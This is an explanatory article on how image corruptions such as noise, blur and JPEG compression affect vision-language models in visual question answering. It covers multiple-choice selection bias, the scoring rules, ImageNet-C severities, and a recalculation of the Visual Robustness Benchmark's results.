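# Image corruption and answer-option selection bias in visual question answering

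## How image questions are asked, corrupted and scored

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer program answers a question about an image, such as "How many people are waiting at the bus stop?" The program replies in its own words or picks an answer from a list. Most programs now used for this are vision-language models, which take an image and text and produce text.

Tests of these models mostly use clear pictures. Pictures from phones, cars and security cameras are often grainy, out of focus or heavily compressed, and a model that answers well on a clear picture may answer badly on a poor version of it. Researchers use "corruption" to mean noise, blur, fog or compression that changes the image but not the question and isn't designed to mislead the model. To measure its effect, they ask the same questions about the clean and corrupted pictures and compare the scores.

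The answer format complicates that comparison. Many tests are multiple-choice, and a model may favor an option because of its letter, position or length. This tendency is called selection bias, which here does not refer to unrepresentative samples. It can raise or lower a score without any change in how well the model uses the image.

### From picture to answer

Most current vision-language models combine a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. Qwen2.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, first resizes both sides of an image to multiples of 28 pixels and then divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), a study on stroke rehabilitation, works out the sizes for video frames 1,088 pixels wide and 704 high.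 Each frame becomes 1,092 by 700 pixels and yields 78 × 50 = 3,900 patches.

The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers. In 28 of the encoder's 32 layers, a patch's vector takes in information only from patches in the same window, which is at most 112 by 112 pixels. In the other four layers, it takes in information from the whole picture. A two-layer network then joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and converts them into one vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors (3,584 numbers in the version with 7 billion parameters). A still photograph of this size therefore reaches the language model as 975 of these vectors, called visual tokens.

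In the notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the encoder E maps the image x to patch vectors, V = E(x), and the connecting network, or projector, P maps those vectors into the language model's space, Z = P(V). The language model processes Z together with the vectors for the question's words, as though the image were more text. It computes a logit, or raw score, for every word or word fragment that could come next, converts the logits into probabilities, selects one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

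Other models fix the picture's size in advance. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 pads the picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, which gives 576 visual tokens. InternVL3.5 takes 448 by 448 pixels and produces 256 tokens for a single view. Google's Gemma 3 starts from 896 by 896 pixels and averages 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the three parts, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an added shortcut that sends features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

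Resizing alters the corruption itself. Suppose an experimenter blurs a square photograph 1,344 pixels across, spreading each point over about four pixels. LLaVA-1.5's resizing shrinks the blur to about one pixel, and would have removed most of the same fine detail from the clean picture anyway. Qwen2.5-VL processes the picture at full size, with the blur intact, unless its settings cap the number of pixels. The same corrupted file can therefore give two models differently corrupted inputs, so a comparison between them partly measures their preprocessing.

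### Free text and multiple choice

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out the free-text version of the task together with a scoring rule. They collected three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, and ten people answered every question. A model's answer earns

score = min(n / 3, 1),

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. If six people call a wall "white", two "off-white" and one "tan", those answers earn 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and "cream" earns nothing unless the tenth person happened to write it. Before comparing, the scoring software lowers capitals, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation and articles.

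The rule allows for disagreement between people but is strict about wording. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MMBench* that exact matching marks "bicycle" wrong when the reference answer is "bike". The rule can also be too generous. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field's datasets and methods, notes that when at least three people answer "yes" to a question and at least three answer "no", both answers earn full marks. Under this rule, a system that always answers "yes" scores 71% on the yes/no questions, when one would expect about 50%. Strictness is probably the bigger problem for corruption tests, since a model that answered "white, possibly grey" about a grainy picture would get no credit even if it had the colour right.

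Multiple-choice answers can be scored without matching words. Agrawal and colleagues also included a multiple-choice format, with 18 candidate answers per question. Some of the wrong answers came from people who had answered without seeing the picture, ten candidates were the most popular answers in the dataset, and the rest were random. Later tests usually have fewer options. MMBench, a benchmark of 3,217 questions, gives two to four options per question, of which one is right. The wrong options are called distractors. Random guessing among K options is right 1/K of the time, which is 25% for four options and 50% for two.

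Many models write a sentence where the test expects a letter, so the scorer has to work out which option the model chose. Liu and colleagues first search the output with fixed rules and, where those fail, have GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, match the text to an option. GPT-4's matches agreed with human judgement in 91.5% of cases. Compared with using the rules alone, adding GPT-4 raised the accuracy of GPT-4v by 3.6 points, from 81.5%, and that of the small model VisualGLM-6B by 23.2 points, from 39.9% to 63.1%. A multiple-choice score can therefore depend heavily on how answers are extracted. If blur makes a model reply that the picture is too unclear to tell, the accuracy drop will partly reflect how the test treats such replies.

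Another way to determine the model's choice is to ignore the generated text and compare the scores the model assigns to the options. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* does this for one of its benchmarks. With logits z₁ to z_K for the K options, option k has probability exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all options, and the K probabilities form the option distribution. This method always produces a choice, even when the image is a black square.

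*Visual Question Answering* objects to the multiple-choice format because a list of options lets a system "peek at the correct answer". MMBench's makers tried to reduce this problem by giving the questions to several language models without the pictures. When more than half of the models answered a question correctly, a person reviewed it and removed it if the text gave the answer away. Other researchers keep such questions and report the no-image baseline, which is the model's accuracy on the text alone. The visual gain is clean accuracy minus this baseline.

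### Position, letter and length

Consider a photograph of a woman with an umbrella and this question:

What is the woman holding?

- A. A phone
- B. An umbrella
- C. A red shopping bag, in both hands
- D. A cup

Position bias is a preference for a place in the list. A model that prefers the first place will tend to pick the phone here, and the cup if the test-maker swaps the contents of A and D. Letter bias, which papers often call token bias, is a preference for a label wherever it appears. In an ordinary list the label "A" always comes first, so swapping contents cannot distinguish the two biases. An experimenter has to move the labels instead, for instance by printing them in the order D, C, B, A. If the model still prefers the top line, it has position bias, and if its preference moves to the bottom line, it has letter bias. Length bias is a preference for longer options and would favour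 the shopping bag. It raises scores on any test whose writers worded the right answers more carefully, and so at greater length, than the distractors.

These preferences don't necessarily lower a score. A model that favors "A" gains on every question whose right answer is A, which is why researchers reorder the options. In circular evaluation, for example, they ask the question once for each rotation of the list. Counting how often a model chooses each letter also helps, but an even 25% per letter can be the wrong baseline. When Liu and colleagues plotted several models' choices next to how often each letter was correct, the correct letters were themselves uneven, because questions with two options have no C or D.

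Selection bias and corruption can interact even if the bias stays constant. Suppose the image favors the umbrella over the phone by 2.0 logits, but the phone gains 0.5 from being listed first. The umbrella wins by 1.5. If blur reduces the image's contribution to 0.3, the phone wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented, and real models may not simply add evidence and bias, but the example gives a reason to expect existing preferences to affect the choice of answer more often when the image is poor.

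### What corruptions do to pixels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, sorted corruptions into four families.

| Family | Types | What some of them imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Dim light; errors in transmitted bits |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A camera out of focus or moving |
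| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Enlargement of a small picture; file compression |

Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG damage a picture in quite different ways, and simple formulas describe each.

For Gaussian noise, let x be the brightness of one colour channel at one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrupted value is

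x′ = clip(x + ε, 0, 1),

where ε is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and "clip" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With σ = 0.18, a mid-grey pixel of 0.50 lands between 0.32 and 0.68 about two times in three. Clipping has a side effect on very bright and very dark areas. A white pixel can only get darker, so a white page turns greyish on average as well as grainy.

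Blur involves no chance. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the old pixel and its neighbours, with weights that shrink with distance. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) writes out the weights for Gaussian blur: a neighbour u pixels across and v pixels down counts with

G(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²).

In a Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ, a neighbour at distance σ has about 61% of the central pixel's weight, and one at distance 3σ has about 1%. Thin features fade most. At σ = 2 pixels, a black line one pixel wide on a white background keeps only about a fifth of its darkness, while the middle of a large black shape stays black.

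JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine checks. It then rounds the strength F of each pattern to a multiple of a step size q:

F′ = q × round(F / q).

A strength of 37 with a step of 16 rounds to 32. A strength of 6 with a step of 40 rounds to 0, which removes the pattern from the block. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and the steps are generally largest for fine patterns, so texture is lost first and the edges of the blocks begin to show.

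### Fixed types at five severities

The usual method for testing corruption comes from ImageNet-C, a dataset that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation pictures, which makes 75 corrupted versions. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) had already applied five distortions to 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with ten strengths of noise and nine of blur. ImageNet-C made this kind of graded test a common benchmark. Its protocol is to test an existing network on the corrupted pictures without training it on them. Four extra types of corruption (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) were included for experimenting before the test.

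The severities are settings in a program. yamle, a software library, includes a version of the ImageNet-C code adapted to different picture sizes, with these values for pictures of 65 pixels or more:

| Severity | Gaussian noise, σ | Gaussian blur, σ in pixels | JPEG quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 6 | 7 |

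For pictures of 32 pixels or fewer, the noise runs only from 0.04 to 0.10. The numbers 1 to 5 are therefore ranks within one type of corruption, and severity 3 blur and severity 3 JPEG may not be equally harmful. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* reports that the networks of its day lost little accuracy between JPEG quality 100 and 20, a range that includes severity 1 in the table. Named levels can't be reliably compared across papers either. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* uses three levels, and its "strong" blur has σ = 2, the same as severity 2 here.

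At the highest severity, the picture may no longer contain the answer. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal image representations, tests on pictures corrupted with Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4. It leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. When a test includes severity 5, some of the drop in accuracy comes from missing information that no model could recover. Measuring how much would require a comparison with people on the same pictures.

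Common corruptions are image changes chosen without regard to the model under test, and researchers measure average accuracy across many of them. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular model fail, and for these researchers measure worst-case accuracy.

### Measuring the drop

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on clean pictures and 72% on blurred ones, its absolute accuracy drop is 80 − 72 = 8 percentage points. Its relative drop is 8 / 80, or 10% of the clean score. From here on, "accuracy drop" means the absolute drop unless stated otherwise.

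The supplement to *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* argues for relative differences because a plain difference depends on the model's clean accuracy. That is reasonable for free-text answers, where a model that guesses scores close to zero on most questions. On multiple-choice tests, relative differences can mislead. The model above and a weaker one that falls from 40% to 36% both lose 10% of their clean scores. But with four options, guessing alone yields 25%, so the stronger model has lost 8 of its 55 points above chance (15%) and the weaker one 4 of its 15 (27%).

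Hendrycks and Dietterich use "relative" in another sense. Their plain measure adds up a network's errors over the five severities and divides the total by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so AlexNet scores 100. The relative measure first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7 on the plain measure and 105.0 on the relative one. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but corruption increased its error slightly more. Anyone who calls a model "more robust" should therefore say which measure improved.

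Some researchers score models without human answers, which lets them test on large collections of images. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, applied 29 image corruptions and measured how closely a model's caption for the corrupted picture matched either the clean picture or the model's caption for the clean picture. They concede that a model whose captions are always poor can still get a high score when its two captions are compared.

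## Free-text answers on corrupted images: the Visual Robustness Benchmark

A model that answers in its own words has no list of options, so a preference for the first option or the letter "A" can't explain a drop in its accuracy on blurred images. Free-text tests therefore show the effects of corruption without position or letter bias, though their scoring has other problems.

The best documented of these tests is *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, which Farhan Ishmam and colleagues presented in February 2025 at WACV, a computer vision conference. Its supplement lists every model's error for every corruption and severity, so anyone can recompute the results, and some of the recomputed results differ from those the paper reports.

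### Two forerunners

Chen, Gu and colleagues compared 11 ways of adapting a trained model to a new task in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023). Full fine-tuning retrains every parameter, while an adapter is a small network added to the model and trained on its own. The study used 20 kinds of image corruption, 19 at five severities each and one that was a plain white picture, for a total of 96 versions. It also used 87 corruptions of the questions, including typos and missing words.

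The study measures relative robustness, the share of its clean score that a model keeps when the input is corrupted. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, a model called CLIP-BART had a clean accuracy of 66.75% with full fine-tuning and kept 84.9% of it at the highest severity of image corruption. With a single adapter, it kept 85.8% of a clean accuracy of 65.35%. The adapter had better relative robustness, but multiplying these figures shows that full fine-tuning still gave slightly more correct answers on corrupted images, about 56.6% compared with 56.0%. Corrupting the questions did more damage than corrupting the images, leaving 73.7% of the clean score with full fine-tuning and 77.6% with the adapter.

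*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* (Verma, Saeidi and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on VQAv2 and on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. The study made six changes to the pictures and, for each change, compared accuracy on 30,000 questions before and after. The results point to a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail much as a blur does, as the most harmful change, although the abstract names Gaussian noise. On VQAv2, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.1% with the filter and from 73.2% to 65.2% with noise. LLaMA-Adapter-V2 gained 2.7 points under Gaussian noise. On CLEVR, LLaVA's accuracy fell by only 6.8 points with the filter, from a much lower clean score of 53.5%. The study has no severity levels, so it can't show whether noise is milder than filtering or just had a gentler setting.

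### Pictures, models and scoring

Ishmam and colleagues took 3,000 pictures and 16,000 question-answer pairs from VQAv2. They applied 14 corruptions at five severities, with settings based on ImageNet-C and on imgaug, an image-processing library. This gives 70 corrupted copies of each picture, or 210,000 images. The reported total of 213,000 "augmented images" includes the 3,000 originals. Ishmam and colleagues call the benchmark the first on a large scale, although Chen and colleagues had already applied 96 corruptions to a VQAv2 test set of about 5,000 pictures.

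Three of the six models (ViLT, BLIP and VLE) are small networks with 87 to 385 million parameters. The fourth is the system from *Plug-and-Play VQA* (2022), or PNP, which chains existing models without further training. One module finds the parts of the image relevant to the question, another captions them, and a third answers the question from the captions. The last two, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, are the only ones that resemble today's vision-language models.

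The benchmark scores answers with the rule from the original VQA dataset, under which an answer gets full marks if at least three people gave it. The error E is 1 minus the average score.

### Accuracy by corruption and severity

PNP's results look wrong. Its error is 35.2% on clean pictures but at least 57.0% at severity 1 of every corruption. The jump appears even with the mildest change in brightness, which raises the other models' error by at most one point. Increasing the brightness severity from 1 to 5 then adds only 1.8 points. Ishmam and colleagues take the jump as a sign that PNP is fragile, and suggest that its matching and captioning modules cause it. It seems more likely that the clean score came from a different set-up.

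The table below gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, averaged over the five models other than PNP and calculated from the errors in the supplement.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 7.1 | 19.8 | 32.8 | 19.6 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 18.1 |
| Snow | 6.4 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| Impulse noise | 3.6 | 8.0 | 19.4 | 9.9 |
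| Defocus blur | 4.3 | 9.2 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 6.9 | 18.2 | 8.6 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 3.3 | 20.8 | 7.4 |
| Speckle noise | 2.4 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| Splatter | 1.0 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 6.1 |
| Elastic warping | 1.2 | 3.9 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Saturation | 1.4 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| JPEG | 0.8 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| Brightness | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

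Shot noise, the grain that appears in low light, is the most harmful corruption, and brightness is the least. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, causes a larger drop at severity 1 than JPEG compression, pixelation or brightness does at severity 5. The average drop across all 14 corruptions grows from 3.1 points at severity 1 to 15.2 at severity 5, but some corruptions don't worsen steadily. Loss of contrast does little harm up to severity 3 and then becomes one of the most harmful.

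The ranking of corruptions depends on the chosen severity settings. Shot noise and Gaussian noise both look like grain, and shot noise lowers performance more than twice as much, but nobody matched their severity levels to produce equal visible damage.

The effect of a corruption also varies by question type. Changing the saturation is fairly harmless overall, but accuracy on "What color is" questions is only 59.7% under saturation changes, compared with 75.8% under elastic warping. "How many" questions do worst under zoom blur, at 35.0%.

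The paper counts the clean images as an extra severity level in its averages, which makes the drops a sixth smaller. For ViLT under shot noise, the error averages 45.1% over the five levels of corruption, but the paper's average accuracy of 57.6% implies an error of 42.4%. The paper's main result is a relative drop of 7 to 10% for the models other than PNP, which becomes 9 to 12% when the clean images are left out of the average.

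### Five measures and one score

Ishmam and colleagues argue that average accuracy misses some things users care about, such as whether a model fails under slight noise. They define five measures, each computed for one model and one corruption. In the formulas below, E₀ is the clean error and E₁ to E₅ are the errors at the five severities. The last column gives each measure for ViLT under shot noise, where the errors from E₀ to E₅ are 0.287, 0.326, 0.374, 0.460, 0.526 and 0.569.

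| Measure | Formula | ViLT, shot noise |
|---|---|---|
| First-drop, F | (E₁ − E₀) / E₀ | 0.136 |
| Range of error, R | (largest E − smallest E) / smallest E | 0.983 |
| Error rate, ρ | slope of the best-fit line through the errors | 0.060 |
| Average error, μ | mean of the errors | 0.424 |
| Average difference, Δ | mean of (E₁ − E₀) to (E₅ − E₀) | 0.164 |

The slope is the sum of (s − mean s) × (E − mean E) divided by the sum of (s − mean s)², where s is the severity. The paper's definitions of R, ρ and μ mention only severities 1 to 5, but its published values match the errors only if we count the clean result as severity 0.

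The five measures have different ranges, so the next step is to rescale each one from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where "lowest" and "highest" refer to all 84 pairs of six models and 14 corruptions. Averaging the scaled values over the corruptions gives five numbers per model. The Visual Robustness Error, or VRE, is their weighted average, with a weight of 0.2 each by default. Lower is better.

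For ViLT, the figures in the supplement give the following.

| Measure | ViLT's average | Lowest pair | Highest pair | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.0548 | −0.0244 | 0.7131 | 0.107 |
| R | 0.4681 | 0.1418 | 1.6782 | 0.212 |
| ρ | 0.0262 | 0.0069 | 0.0790 | 0.268 |
| μ | 0.3426 | 0.2175 | 0.5822 | 0.343 |
| Δ | 0.0667 | 0.0082 | 0.2762 | 0.218 |

The average error, for example, becomes (0.3426 − 0.2175) / (0.5822 − 0.2175) = 0.343. The five scaled values sum to 1.148, so their mean is 0.230, which matches the VRE in the paper's main comparison. A second table has 0.221 for the same model, and its values for BLIP and VLE also differ from those in the main comparison. The errors in the supplement support the main comparison's values.

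Rescaling makes each model's VRE depend on which other models are tested. PNP has the highest F, μ and Δ. Without PNP, ViLT's VRE would rise from 0.230 to 0.285 with no change in its answers. ViLT would still rank first, but its lead over LLaVA-7B would shrink from about 0.03 to 0.01.

### How the weights change the ranking

Users can set their own weights by giving each of the five measures a preference score p. A measure's weight is exp(p) divided by the sum of exp(p) over all five. If four measures have the same score and the fifth scores 1.79 higher, the fifth gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.1 each. Ishmam and colleagues suggest giving more weight to first-drop and average error when corruption will be slight, and to range and error rate when images will get steadily worse.

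The weights change the ranking. In the table, accuracies are percentages, and "corrupted" means the average over all corruptions at severities 1 to 5. Average error has a weight of 0.6 in the last column.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Corrupted | Drop, points | VRE, equal weights | VRE, 0.6 on μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 87 million | 71.3 | 64.6 | 6.7 | 0.230 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA-7B | 7 billion | 78.3 | 70.5 | 7.8 | 0.258 | 0.22 |
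| BLIP | 385 million | 78.2 | 69.5 | 8.7 | 0.286 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA-13B | 13 billion | 79.8 | 71.1 | 8.7 | 0.290 | 0.22 |
| VLE | 378 million | 77.1 | 67.7 | 9.4 | 0.316 | 0.28 |
| PNP | 223 million | 64.8 | 40.5 | 24.3 | 0.712 | 0.82 |

ViLT ranks first when all five measures have equal weight, but falls to fifth when average error has a weight of 0.6. The paper names LLaVA-13B as the new leader, but recalculation puts LLaVA-7B just ahead, at 0.217 to 0.223 (lower is better). A weight of about 0.31 on average error is enough for LLaVA-7B to overtake ViLT, if the other four measures share the remaining weight equally.

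ViLT does well under equal weights because only one of the five metrics, average error, measures how many questions a model gets wrong. The other four measure change, and F and R also divide by an error, usually the clean one, which counts against accurate models. Under shot noise at severity 5, LLaVA-13B has a lower error than ViLT (54.1% versus 56.9%) but a larger range of error (1.68 versus 0.98), because its clean error is lower.

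### Model size, clean accuracy and robustness

Ishmam and colleagues conclude that larger or more accurate models are not necessarily more robust. ViLT has the fewest parameters, the lowest clean accuracy apart from PNP, and the smallest drop on corrupted images. LLaVA-13B loses slightly more than LLaVA-7B.

That holds if robustness means losing little accuracy. Accuracy on the corrupted images probably matters more to someone choosing a model, and by that measure the six models rank in the same order as on clean images. LLaVA-13B is best in both cases, and ViLT is second to last.

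The evidence on model size is limited. ViLT and LLaVA also differ in design and training, so only the two versions of LLaVA allow a reasonably direct comparison. The larger version scores 1.5 points higher on clean images, 0.6 points higher on corrupted ones, and almost no higher under the strongest shot noise.

### What free-text scoring leaves in

A model can guess from the question even without listed options. When Chen and colleagues replaced the VQAv2 pictures with white rectangles, their adapted models kept more than half of their accuracy on clean images. With full fine-tuning, accuracy was still above 33%.

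Such guessing makes corruption look less harmful. LLaVA-7B loses 7.8 points from 78.3, or 10% of its clean score. If it too could score about 33 points without the image, only 45 points would depend on the image, and corruption would have removed 17% of those. Ishmam and colleagues report no such baseline, so the true figure is unknown. Yes/no questions are especially easy to guess, which may be one reason why accuracy under shot noise is still 73.1% on "Is this" questions but only 31.2% on "What is" questions.

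A model may also be biased towards certain answers. ViLT answered "green" when asked for the colour of a tree in a black-and-white photograph. The reference answer from the colour version was also "green", so the scoring rule would have given ViLT full marks. The Visual Robustness Benchmark leaves out greyscale images for this reason, since they would have needed new reference answers.

The same difficulty affects some corruptions that they kept. ViLT's mistakes on corrupted pictures include "gray" for a blue sky and "cloudy" for sunny weather. Depending on the corruption, those may be fair descriptions of the altered picture. Ishmam and colleagues acknowledge that at high severities a few questions become impossible even for people. A model that replies "unanswerable" to such a question gets no marks, even though the answer is sensible.

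Exact matching is also still too strict, but the alternatives have faults. Verma and colleagues had a language model, Zephyr-7B, decide whether each answer agreed with the reference, and they warn that it may make mistakes. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. This rule lets "mountain bike" match "bike", but taken literally, it also lets "snow" match "no".

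### Results on newer models

The models in the benchmark are now several generations old, so its figures mainly describe models of that period. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes newer vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data include many imperfect images. Its tests focus on the corruptions that still cause problems.

Erol tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M on 100 questions about blurred pictures. Both models had answered all 100 correctly on the clean pictures, and each got three wrong on the blurred ones. The blur was mild. Its nominal σ was 2 pixels, but a window of 5 by 5 pixels cut off its outer part and reduced the actual spread to about 1.3 pixels. Three mistakes in 100 are too few to establish that the two models are equally robust, and the result is little evidence of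 how they would handle stronger blur.

The doubt about whether larger models are more robust has held up better. In *BRUCE* (2026), a test on scientific questions, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B are both among the most robust models, although the latter has about nine times as many parameters. The two also differ in design and training, so size may still help when those are the same.

Later researchers have also questioned what an average drop in accuracy can show. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that many test questions get nearly the same answer whatever happens to the picture, so they provide weak evidence about corruption. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) finds that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash often fail when a picture is shifted by a few pixels or a question is reworded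 without changing its meaning. Average accuracy can miss such instability, because a change to the picture that makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right leaves the average the same.

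## Which abilities suffer from which corruptions

A corruption can make a model fail one question about an image without affecting its answer to another. In the Visual Robustness Benchmark, models did badly on colour questions when saturation changed and on counting questions under zoom blur. Other researchers have applied the same corruptions to tests of different abilities, including reading a sign, recognising an object and working out a figure from a chart.

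### Reading text and recognising objects

*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) tested one model, LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, on two sets of questions. TextVQA-C has 5,000 questions about writing in photographs, such as the year on a calendar. GQA-C has 12,578 questions about objects, their properties and their positions, such as "Is it overcast?" The study applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions (15 standard and four extra) to every picture, each at five severities.

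The model answered 57.5% of the TextVQA questions and 62.5% of the GQA questions correctly on clean images. The table gives approximate accuracies at severity 5 for nine of the corruptions, along with the drops calculated from them.

| Corruption | TextVQA-C, % | Drop, points | GQA-C, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 45 | 12.5 | 45 | 17.5 |
| Zoom blur | 45 | 12.5 | 51 | 11.5 |
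| Elastic warping | 51.6 | 5.9 | 49.3 | 13.2 |
| Contrast | 51.6 | 5.9 | 52.7 | 9.8 |
| Motion blur | 51.5 | 6 | 53 | 9.5 |
| Impulse noise | 53 | 4.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Frost | 53 | 4.5 | 53 | 9.5 |
| Speckle noise | 54 | 3.5 | 54 | 8.5 |
| Glass blur | 56 | 1.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

Usama and colleagues conclude that blur and snow harm reading most, and that frost and impulse noise do the most harm on object questions. Their figures only partly support this. Zoom blur is one of the two worst corruptions for reading, and Chen and colleagues found it the most harmful image corruption for older models. But glass blur is the mildest corruption in the table for reading, although the paper's overall analysis lists it among the most damaging. On GQA-C, frost was the most harmful weather corruption, but pixelation, elastic warping, glass blur and impulse noise all did more harm.

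Except under zoom blur, the model lost more points on object questions than on reading questions. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since even the mildest contrast change lowered GQA accuracy from 62.5% to 59%. Measured from severity 1 rather than the clean score, the drops under contrast changes were nearly the same, at 6.3 points on GQA-C and 5.8 on TextVQA-C.

The glass blur result is puzzling because glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, which should damage small letters. Image size may explain it. Glass blur moves pixels by a fixed distance, while zoom blur grows with the image, so LLaVA-1.5's resizing would remove most of the glass blur from a large image but leave the zoom blur. If the TextVQA images were larger than the GQA ones, the same glass blur setting would have damaged them less.

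The two tests are also scored differently, since TextVQA-C accepts any of several people's answers and GQA-C accepts only one. Asking a reading question and an object question about the same corrupted picture would give a cleaner comparison.

### The frequency account

Usama and colleagues explain their results in terms of the frequencies in an image. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, like the ones JPEG uses. Low frequencies are slow changes in brightness across the picture and carry broad shapes. High frequencies are rapid changes and carry edges, texture and the strokes of small letters.

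Blur weakens the high frequencies. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the strength of a pattern with f waves per pixel by

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

After a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 93% of its contrast. One that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps less than 1%.

Noise drawn independently for each pixel is about equally strong at every frequency. Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so the noise mainly obscures fine detail.

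The last step concerns the vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses a transformer, a network in which each patch repeatedly takes in information from the others through self-attention. In simplified form, patch i receives

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the vector of patch j and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. This is a weighted average, and averages smooth. If neighbouring patches alternate between 1 and 0 and all weights are equal, every patch ends up at 0.5 and the alternation is gone. If all patches start at 1, they stay at 1. Usama and colleagues infer that transformers favour low frequencies, so corruptions that preserve broad structure should do little harm and those that add competing fine patterns should do a lot.

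JPEG compression, which mostly removes fine patterns, did little harm on either test. Snow and spatter, which add specks, hurt reading more than fog did.

This reasoning has a gap. An encoder that smoothed away high frequencies would smooth away noise too, so noise should be fairly harmless. Usama and colleagues say that noise conflicts with the encoder's preference, but they don't explain why this conflict would do more to hurt performance than to cancel the noise. The smoothing also happens between patches, and each patch in LLaVA-1.5 is 14 pixels wide. A pen stroke three pixels wide fits inside a patch, where the encoder's first layer can weigh each pixel separately.

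Other results need extra explanations. Elastic warping was one of the most harmful corruptions on GQA-C, although Usama and colleagues acknowledge that it barely changes the frequencies within a region. They attribute the harm to shifted positions. They say glass blur is mild on TextVQA-C because it preserves low frequencies, and harmful on GQA-C because it removes middle frequencies. They describe brightness changes as preserving the frequencies in one passage and as disrupting the high ones in another.

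So the explanation was matched to the results afterwards. Testing it would require removing or adding one band of frequencies at a time, which Usama and colleagues did not do. They also claim that convolutional networks, an older design, react differently, but they could not check this because they used only one model, which was transformer-based.

*Response Wide Shut?* measured the effects of noise, blur and snow at several stages inside vision-language models. The effects on the visual features did not carry over well to the answers, so the answers looked the most robust. Damage in the encoder is therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

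### Five groups of abilities in MLLM-IC

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, divided both the questions and the corruptions more finely. Their benchmark, MLLM-IC, covers 34 specific abilities and 40 types of corruption. The abilities form five groups:

- global context, such as the mood or layout of a scene;
- recognition of objects and their parts;
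- spatial perception;
- reasoning from outside knowledge;
- logical reasoning from the material given.

For corruptions whose strength has no natural limit, they set the top severity at a level where people can still recognise the picture. This avoids some of the unrecognisable images found in ImageNet-C, although small text in the picture may still be unreadable.

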